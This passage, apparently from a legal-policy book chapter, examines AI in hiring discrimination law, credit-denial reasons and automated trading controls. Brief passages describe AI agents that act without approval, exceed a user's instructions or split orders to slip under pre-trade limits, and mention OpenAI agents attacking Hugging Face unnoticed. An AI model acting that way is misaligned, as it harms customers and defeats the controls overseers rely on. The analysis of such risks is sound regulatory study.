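This makes the choice of goal very important. Xerox reportedly found that call-centre workers who lived close to the office stayed longer, but decided not to score applicants on their commute because doing so could disadvantage people from minority neighbourhoods. A model trained only to predict turnover would not have excluded commute for that reason. The measure of success may itself be biased. If managers have given women lower ratings than they deserved, a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will underrate women too and still pass its validation study.

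The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would make the employer's defence far easier. The office, part of the Justice Department, gives legal advice to the executive branch, and its opinions do not bind courts. It concluded in June that a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related. Almost any model that predicts something useful would meet that standard. The opinion is hard to reconcile with the statute's history. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court said that a practice must serve an employer's goals "in a significant way", which requires more than convenience. Congress considered even that decision too generous to employers and passed the 1991 amendment partly to reverse it.

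### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

AI probably helps a claimant most when she has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Developers can usually train many versions of a model that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual applicants. Suppose the vendor in the first example trains 200 versions and finds one that picks equally good workers while passing 29 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's rises from 0.70 to 0.90. A vendor can find such an alternative with some extra computing time, whereas an employer in 1975 would have had to write and validate a new exam.

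The claimant cannot run that search without the model and its training data. The parties may also disagree about what counts as equally effective. After civil rights groups raised concerns about the online lender Upstart, the company agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its lending model. The firm found a version with smaller racial gaps and somewhat lower accuracy, but it and Upstart could not agree whether that version was a viable alternative. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the claimant would have to prove that her alternative serves the employer just as well, taking cost into account. A version that is slightly less accurate but much fairer would rarely qualify.

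A vendor that searches for a fairer version faces a legal risk too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had qualified at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination against those who had done well. An employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a vendor could violate Title VII by replacing its model to comply with the statute.

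*Ricci* does not require that conclusion. The firefighters had studied for the exam and taken it, whereas applicants have no stake in a model that nobody has used yet. The Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing between versions of a model before deployment seems to fit. Changing the model after seeing who made the shortlist would be much riskier, and the 1991 amendment expressly forbids adjusting people's scores because of their race or sex.

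The dispute also affects rules that regulate the tool. In 2022 the federal government sued Meta over how its algorithms showed housing adverts to different racial groups, and Meta settled by adding a second algorithm to rebalance the results. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed 75 federal and state proposals and statutes on AI discrimination and found that more than 80 per cent regulated what AI systems produce, by requiring developers or users to test, audit, report or adjust the results. If correcting unequal results is itself discrimination, many of these laws are at risk too. The chapter recommends reading *Ricci* narrowly for people and machines alike, rather than making an exception for AI.

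### Are algorithms easier to test than people?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A screening program can leave good records, and an investigator can rerun it on altered CVs. The people who build the model also have to choose the outcome it predicts, the information it can use and the past cases it learns from. An investigator can examine each choice and work out how much of a disparity comes from it. The four authors emphasise that all this depends on companies keeping the training data and being obliged to produce it.

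Barocas and Selbst argued that deleting an applicant's sex from the data does not stop a model from using it, because other details carry the same information. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting program after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", according to a 2018 Reuters report. That proxy was easy to recognise, but a model can also combine dozens of harmless-looking details that together identify women fairly well. An investigator can find this only if she knows which applicants are women.

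Often nobody has recorded applicants' race, sex or age. American lenders must collect race and sex for mortgages, but the rules generally forbid them to ask about either for most other loans. Auditors therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses. Those estimates are wrong for many individuals and can make a racial gap appear larger or smaller than it is. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* have run into the same problem with age.

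Data on employees' race and sex may soon become scarcer too. Since 1966, American companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year how many men, women and members of each racial group work in ten job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. In its proposal, the commission describes the data as "unnecessary to enforce anti-discrimination laws". The reports count employees rather than applicants, so nobody could test a screening program with them alone, but they help investigators decide which employers to examine.

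An investigator who has the model, the training data and the applicants' characteristics can learn more about discrimination from a program than from a recruiter. A claimant without them may learn less, because a recruiter can at least testify. Legislatures can reduce this disadvantage. California's 2025 employment regulations, for example, require employers to keep the data from automated decision systems for four years.

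### Experiments on language models

Economists have long studied discrimination by sending employers matched CVs under different names. In the largest American experiment, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. Running the same experiment on a language model takes far less time and doesn't require staff at real companies to read fictitious CVs.

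*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied Kline and colleagues' method to 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of applications for each. A model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points, almost the same gap as among the human employers. It was the only one of the 14 to favour white-sounding names, and the direction reversed in later models. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names.

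Other experiments found more complicated patterns. In a 2025 article in PNAS Nexus, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. An and colleagues estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested ten open models with 121,600 requests each and found that the models' biases were correlated. Some of the requests changed graduation dates to make applicants look older.

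The newer models' preferences can still be unlawful. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that Title VII protects members of majority groups on the same terms as everyone else. A white man rejected because of his name would have as good a claim as a Black woman rejected because of hers.

The measured results depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that instructions telling models not to discriminate worked well in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent in favour of Black and female applicants. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect the result about as much as the applicant's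 group does. A vendor acting honestly could therefore get an audit that finds no discrimination because it tested its model with shorter instructions than its customers use.

These experiments also can't measure disparate impact, because matched CVs reveal unequal treatment but only real applicants can reveal unequal results. A model that gives Emily and Greg identical scores for the same CV may still pass far fewer women than men, because real men and women do not have the same CVs. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs to compare general language models with a specialised hiring model. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 under the specialised model and 0.809 under the best general one, just above four-fifths. When applicants were grouped by both race and sex, the lowest ratios were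 0.906 and 0.773. Eightfold, the vendor of the specialised model, ran the study, so an independent replication would be welcome.

A recruiter who makes the final choice may not correct the AI's bias. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90 per cent of the time.

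### Reasons for refusing credit

Rejected loan applicants in the United States have a right to know why they were turned down, which rejected job applicants usually lack. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the detailed rules that implement it, a lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low is not enough. This is a decision rule, since it applies equally to a loan officer who turned her down after a conversation.

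A traditional scorecard makes it easy to meet the duty to give reasons for a denial. It awards points for items such as income and length of employment, so the lender can list the items on which the applicant lost the most points. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to measure those losses by comparing her with the average applicant or with people who only just passed.

A neural network does not assign a fixed number of points to each item, because the effect of one item may depend on another. Many lenders therefore use a method based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a model gives a typical approved applicant 700 points and gives this applicant 580. With her income and the typical applicant's debts, the score is 660. With her debts and the typical income, it is 650.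 Her income lowers the score by 40 points if the lender changes it first (700 to 660) and by 70 if it changes it second (650 to 580), an average of 55. Her debts lower it by 50 or 80, an average of 65. The averages add up to the 120-point difference, and the lender reports her debts as the main reason.

The calculation is exact, but the reason it produces depends partly on the lender's choices. If the lender compared the applicant with people who barely passed instead of typical approved applicants, income might come first. Real models can have hundreds of inputs, many of them related, so the software estimates the averages and may arbitrarily split the effect between two inputs that measure nearly the same thing. An accurate reason may also be useless to the applicant, because Regulation B does not require lenders to explain why a factor counts against someone. She could learn that the problem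 was where she shops without learning what to do about it.

Lenders can meet the duty to give reasons reasonably well when they use ordinary machine-learning models. They probably could not do so with a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and makes the decision. Attributing the decision to thousands of individual words would not produce a usable reason, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, said in 2022 that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate reasons. A bank could instead use a language model to extract figures from the statements and a simpler model to make the decision.

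The reasons given for a rejection help an applicant correct an error or improve her chances, but they seldom reveal discrimination. A lender could truthfully tell thousands of women that it rejected them because they had not been in their jobs long enough. Only a comparison of approval rates would show that it rejected women more often than men.

### When the government stops enforcing the rule

In Shavell's model, a firm takes less care when the chance of having to pay falls. The US government has lowered that chance considerably since January 2025, although Title VII's text has not changed. Chang lists several of the steps. On 27 January 2025, the EEOC withdrew its 2023 guidance on how disparate impact applies to algorithms used in hiring. In April, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 announced a policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told agencies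 to give such cases low priority. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

The effect of repeal depends on the statute. Title VII itself contains the disparate impact test, so applicants can still sue, as Derek Mobley has. Title VI does not contain the test, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate impact rules made under it. When the Justice Department repealed its rules, nobody else could enforce them. Enforcement of Title VII is also substantially weaker, because the EEOC decided in September 2025 to close its pending disparate impact investigations, and a rejected applicant lacks its lawyers and its power to demand an employer's records.

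The EEOC is also preparing to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths figure. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the rescission to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that they will still face liability after the guidelines are gone. Rescission could even hurt careful employers, who would lose an official method for showing that their tests are valid.

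Lending law has changed more. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. Regulation B had indicated the opposite for nearly 50 years. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it does not change the duty to give reasons.

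Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., with co-plaintiffs including SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models. On 29 October the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued in Boston (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Since *Loper Bright*, judges do not have to defer to either the bureau's old interpretation or its new one.

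The doctrine still covers some lending. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that the Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply, and that deliberately using a proxy remains intentional discrimination. A bank's mortgage model can therefore break federal law by its results alone, but its credit card model probably cannot unless the courts overturn the rule. New York and New Jersey are moving in the opposite direction from Washington. Both have recently written their own disparate impact protections, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) notes.

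### Tool rules in New York, Texas and Colorado

Rules that regulate the tool also have enforcement problems. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, its audit law for hiring software, in July 2023. The law requires an independent auditor to calculate selection ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

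The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 complies with it. But publishing that ratio gives rejected applicants excellent evidence for a Title VII claim, so employers have a strong incentive to decide that the law does not cover them. The city's rules make that easy, because they cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human decision.

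Few employers appear to comply. For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or is exempt. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published a critical review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Fines start at $500, much less than an audit costs.

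Texas chose a rule that is harder to break than one based on results. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. An employer that trains a model on its past hires does not break this law just because the model passes women at 70 per cent of the men's rate. Employers were already liable for intentional discrimination, so the Act mainly extends liability to developers, who rarely intend to discriminate.

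Colorado has retreated from the most ambitious of these laws, its AI Act of 2024. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court. The attorney general then said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier one was "pretty aggressive".

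DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new statute drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The statute instead requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's general ban on employment discrimination will still govern the decision itself. The new law would help the payroll clerk most if it meant that she was told a program had screened her and that her lawyer had documents to request.

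## Trading that runs faster than supervision

Discrimination cases are slow, but an applicant who wins one years later can still recover lost pay. A faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone works out what is wrong with it.

Finance had decision rules long before machines traded. The US Congress banned market manipulation in 1934, and brokers have long had to supervise their staff and hold enough capital to pay their debts. These rules apply to a program's orders as they do to a person's. But they relied largely on a supervisor noticing trouble in time, or on a regulator punishing violations afterwards. A market crash in 2010 and a broker's near-collapse in 2012 showed that automated trading could leave supervisors very little time to step in.

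### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because investors worried about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what followed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

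The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts partly by hand and with attention to price.

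At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. The exchange's executive chairman told the Senate that trading reopened at 1056.75 and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes (Duffy, 2010).

Individual shares took longer to recover, because many trading firms had withdrawn after their own systems paused. Procter & Gamble fell by about 36 per cent, according to the SEC, and shares in a few companies traded for a cent. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2:40 p.m., so sales at half that price stood. The SEC initially counted 286 affected securities.

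The mutual fund company had broken no rule by selling, and the exchange's first review found no evidence of illegal activity by anyone else. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation, including spoofing, that they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The five-second pause had helped the market on the day of the crash, years before the law against manipulation was enforced against him.

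### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in roughly 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares, and never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

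When flagged orders reached the eighth server that morning, they triggered Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because the function that should have stopped it no longer worked. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up but could not tell where they came from. The technology team then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

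The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these had built up at a steady pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

This case is a problem for the theory of deterrence. Knight bore most of the loss itself, needed an emergency investment of about $400 million within days, and merged with a rival the following year. The SEC's penalty of $12 million was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost. No lawsuit could have given Knight a much stronger reason to be careful, but it had failed to recognise the danger.

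### Limits that act before the trade

Knight had breached the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), and its case was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or lend that access to customers. Some brokers had been letting fast-trading customers send orders in the broker's name without any check.

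The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to check orders before they reach the exchange. The broker sets a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed it. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size, either individually or over a short period. The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

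The rule requires little proof about a firm's state of mind. The SEC found that Knight had violated it "willfully", which in securities law meant only that Knight knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule.

Knight found it much easier to produce the paperwork than to make its controls work. Its staff reviewed the controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October another Knight system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not check whether others had similar weaknesses. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, though having them did not guarantee that it complied.

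The EU has more detailed rules. Article 17 of its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms that engage in algorithmic trading to test and monitor their systems, prevent erroneous orders and tell their regulator that they trade this way. The European Commission set out the details in *General Organisational Requirements*, which has applied since January 2018.

Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market, get a designated person's approval, and limit its positions and the size and price of its orders. Once the algorithm is running, automatic controls must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. After a set number of repeated executions, a "throttle" must disable the strategy until a designated employee restarts it. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of unexpected trading.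 The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders.

A review of the new code might have found the server Knight had missed, and a throttle could have stopped Power Peg within seconds. A kill function could have stopped the loss from growing, but it cancels only unfilled orders, so it could not have undone 4 million completed trades.

### Price bands and halts

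Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone at once. In the United States, all share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent during the day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Since 2013, each share has had a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

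| Control | What it does | When the duty applies | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Rejects orders over a limit | To every order through the broker | Decision rule |
| US price bands and halts | Block extreme prices or pause trading | To all trading in the share or market | Decision rule |
| EU testing and approval | Look for faults before use | If a firm uses trading algorithms | Tool rule |
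| EU order limits, throttle and kill function | Block orders, disable strategies, cancel orders | If a firm uses trading algorithms | Tool rule |

The two American controls apply equally whether a person or a program enters an order with too many zeros. They therefore regulate the decision rather than the tool, even though regulators wrote them with fast computers in mind.

In practice, Article 17 differs less from a decision rule than the table suggests, because when almost everyone in an industry uses a tool, a rule about the tool covers almost the same conduct as a rule about the decision. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) observes in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. It also expects firms that trade without algorithms to have some way of stopping erroneous orders, under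 their general duty to manage risk.

### Do the controls work?

The best evidence for pre-trade limits is a trading error at Citigroup that they only partly stopped. On 2 May 2022 a trader at the bank in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply for a few minutes, especially in the Nordic countries. The bank's software had displayed hundreds of warnings, but the trader could dismiss them without reading them all. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

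A person made the mistake and an algorithm spread it, so a rule confined to AI would have been a poor fit. After the crash, ESMA reviewed firms' controls and found that most firms had them, but that many of the controls were inconsistent or weak. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA asks for "hard blocks" that a trader cannot override alone. It also wants limits on the whole order as well as on the small orders into which an algorithm divides it, because each small order may look harmless.

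The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has found similar weaknesses. Its *Market Access Controls* (2018) describes a firm that had set a credit limit of several billion dollars, which may be too high to ever stop an order. FINRA's more recent findings, in *Market Access Rule*, include unreasonable limits and brokers that rely on vendors' controls without understanding them.

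Trading halts have a mixed record. The American market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that studied them, concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. But nobody can know what would have happened without the halts, and the group included exchanges that operate the system. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual securities, mostly exchange-traded funds, made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. China abandoned its market-wide halts within a week of introducing them in January 2016. It had set the two triggers at falls of 5 and 7 per cent, so close together that investors seem to have rushed to sell before the second halt.

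### Comparing harm time with response time

People can supervise a machine only if they have time to intervene before the harm becomes irreversible. Let H be the time from the start of a fault until that point, D the time needed to detect the fault, and S the time needed to stop it. Human supervision can prevent irreversible harm if

D + S < H

If D + S is longer than H, the law needs precautions taken beforehand or controls that act automatically. Liability is still useful because it gives a firm a reason to pay for good controls, but it has to influence the firm before the program starts.

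When irreversible harm builds up gradually, its size depends on the response time. At Knight's average rate of loss, an alert after five seconds followed by two minutes to disconnect the router would have meant losing about $21 million. An automatic limit that acted within one second would have reduced the loss to about $170,000. These figures are rough because part of Knight's loss came from closing the positions later, but they show why a well-trained employee with a kill switch is a poor substitute for an automatic limit.

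A slow harm can also escape supervision if nobody notices it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for far longer than Knight's router was out of control, but a faster way to shut the agents down would have made little difference because OpenAI had not noticed the attack.

Legislators and exchanges can lengthen H as well as shorten D and S. The exchanges did so in 2010 when they cancelled the most extreme trades. But cancellation can hurt an honest buyer, who may already have resold the shares. The exchanges later adopted clearer and narrower criteria, and they cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Since October 2024, British law has also let banks that suspect fraud hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer, whether a person or a program ordered it.

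### Where regulators kept to neutral rules

By this test, investment advice has less need for special rules than trading does. A bad recommendation can cost a customer a lot of money, but usually over months, and a regulator can order the firm to repay it. FINRA told brokers in June 2024 that its rules are meant to be "technologically neutral" and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. A broker must therefore supervise a chatbot's messages to customers as it would an employee's.

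In July 2023 the SEC tried a different approach, proposing a rule on "predictive data analytics". It would have required brokers and investment advisers to look for conflicts of interest in the technology they used with investors, and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests. If a firm earns money from each trade, for instance, its app might learn to send prompts that make customers trade more often.

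Critics called the SEC's proposal a rule against a tool. Its definition of the technology was so broad that it could have covered a simple spreadsheet that forecasts returns. The same conflict of interest would have brought extra duties if it came from software but not if it came from a salesperson. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against the proposal, objected that it abandoned the agency's neutrality about technology. Brokers already had to act in retail customers' best interest when recommending an investment, and advisers owed their clients a broader duty of loyalty.

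The SEC's strongest argument was that a prompt in an app can influence a customer without legally counting as a recommendation. But it could have closed that gap with a decision rule that extended the brokers' duty to any message designed to make customers trade, whether a person or software sent it. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others and said that any future rule would require a new proposal.

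Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has declined to write rules specifically for AI. It argues that its existing rulebook is flexible enough, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. The FCA's Consumer Duty, for example, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which could oblige them to check that an AI system does not discriminate against vulnerable people.

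This position is less technology-neutral than it sounds. The FCA can do without an AI rule for trading partly because Britain kept MiFID II's duties for algorithmic trading after leaving the EU.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) accused British regulators of a "wait and see" attitude that exposes consumers and the financial system to harm. The committee called on the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests for market shocks that AI systems might cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee.

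The case for stress tests is strong, since a regulator that waits for a crash to learn how trading systems react to each other will learn too late. Regulators can more easily wait for experience in consumer protection, but firms still need to know what the rules' general wording requires. A senior manager who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent a breach cannot tell from that phrase whether to study how a model works or just read its test results. *AI in financial services* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that the FCA also began a broader inquiry in January, the Mills Review, into how AI affects retail financial services.

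### AI agents that trade

ESMA's non-binding briefing explains how the EU's trading rules apply to AI (ESMA, 2026). Neither MiFID II nor the Commission's detailed rules mention AI, but they apply whenever a program determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. A firm cannot avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order, because the program has still chosen the parameters. The rules don't cover a program that only points out an opportunity if a person then decides on the order and places it without an algorithm.

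The EU AI Act adds little here because it does not currently classify trading systems as high-risk. Under the trading rules, an investment firm remains fully responsible when it uses a vendor's algorithm, and ESMA says the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. These rules avoid the argument in *Mobley* over whether a vendor is a legal agent, but they do not cover vendors that are not investment firms.

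ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests whenever they retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a substantially different model that nobody has tested. But tests will probably reveal less about an AI agent than about Knight's router. A retest in 2005 could have exposed Power Peg's missing counter, because the fault would have appeared every time. An agent built on a language model may respond differently when given the same market data twice, and it may encounter news unlike anything in its tests.

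Pre-trade limits have an advantage here because they can block an oversized order regardless of the reasoning behind it. They work only if the agent cannot change them, which is a good reason to keep them under the broker's exclusive control. The broker also has to check the combined size of an agent's orders, since the agent could learn to split a large sale into smaller orders that each fall within the limit.

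FINRA warned in its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms track and restrict what agents do.

The Market Access Rule does little about an agent that exceeds its user's instructions. Suppose a customer connects an AI agent to an account holding $50,000 and asks it to invest cautiously. Within seconds the agent puts all the money into one volatile share. The customer can afford the trade, and its price and size are normal, so the broker's filter lets it through. The filter protects the broker and the market from oversized orders and obvious mistakes, but it has no way to check whether the customer wanted the trade.

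A regulator could require brokers to offer a loss limit, or a short delay on unusual orders, that only the account's owner can lift. If the rule covered every account operated by someone or something other than its owner, it would also protect the customers of a reckless human adviser.

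## One system making millions of similar decisions

Courts apply most decision rules to one rejected applicant or one unpaid claim at a time, much as a broker's filter checks one order at a time. This works well enough when many different people make the decisions, because they make different mistakes. A single system can repeat the same mistake millions of times, which changes who is harmed and how likely anyone is to challenge the mistake.

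### The same mistake at every employer

Suppose the payroll clerk is well qualified and applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it gives them the same result, the chance is one in ten.

Sharing a model concentrates the same number of mistakes on fewer people. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to all ten employers, and the employers wrongly reject about 1,000 of the 10,000 applications. If the employers' mistakes are independent, almost three-quarters of the applicants are wrongly rejected at most once. If the employers share a model, about 100 applicants cannot get an interview anywhere, and the rest are never wrongly rejected. Each employer's pass rates are the same either way, so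 a disparate impact claim against one employer would not reveal the difference.

Discrimination law may not cover the exclusion. If the model misreads two-column CVs, the people it rejects need not share a protected characteristic, and a private employer in America is generally free to turn someone down for a silly reason. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary decision by one employer usually does the applicant no moral wrong, but that it does when the same arbitrary standard shuts her out of a large part of the job market. One remedy they discuss is to introduce randomness. Each employer could, for example, interview a few people drawn by lot from just below its cut-off.

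A shared model can also hurt the employers that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, take the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get the first choice on an independent ranking, unless the other firm had already hired that person.

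Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. For a human evaluator, a ranking becomes half as likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order, so the evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time. For the algorithm, each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46, so it ranks the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time. The table shows the expected value of each firm's hire.

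| | Firm B uses its own evaluator | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses its own evaluator | A 6.21, B 6.21 | A 6.14, B 6.38 |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | A 6.38, B 6.14 | A 6.18, B 6.18 |

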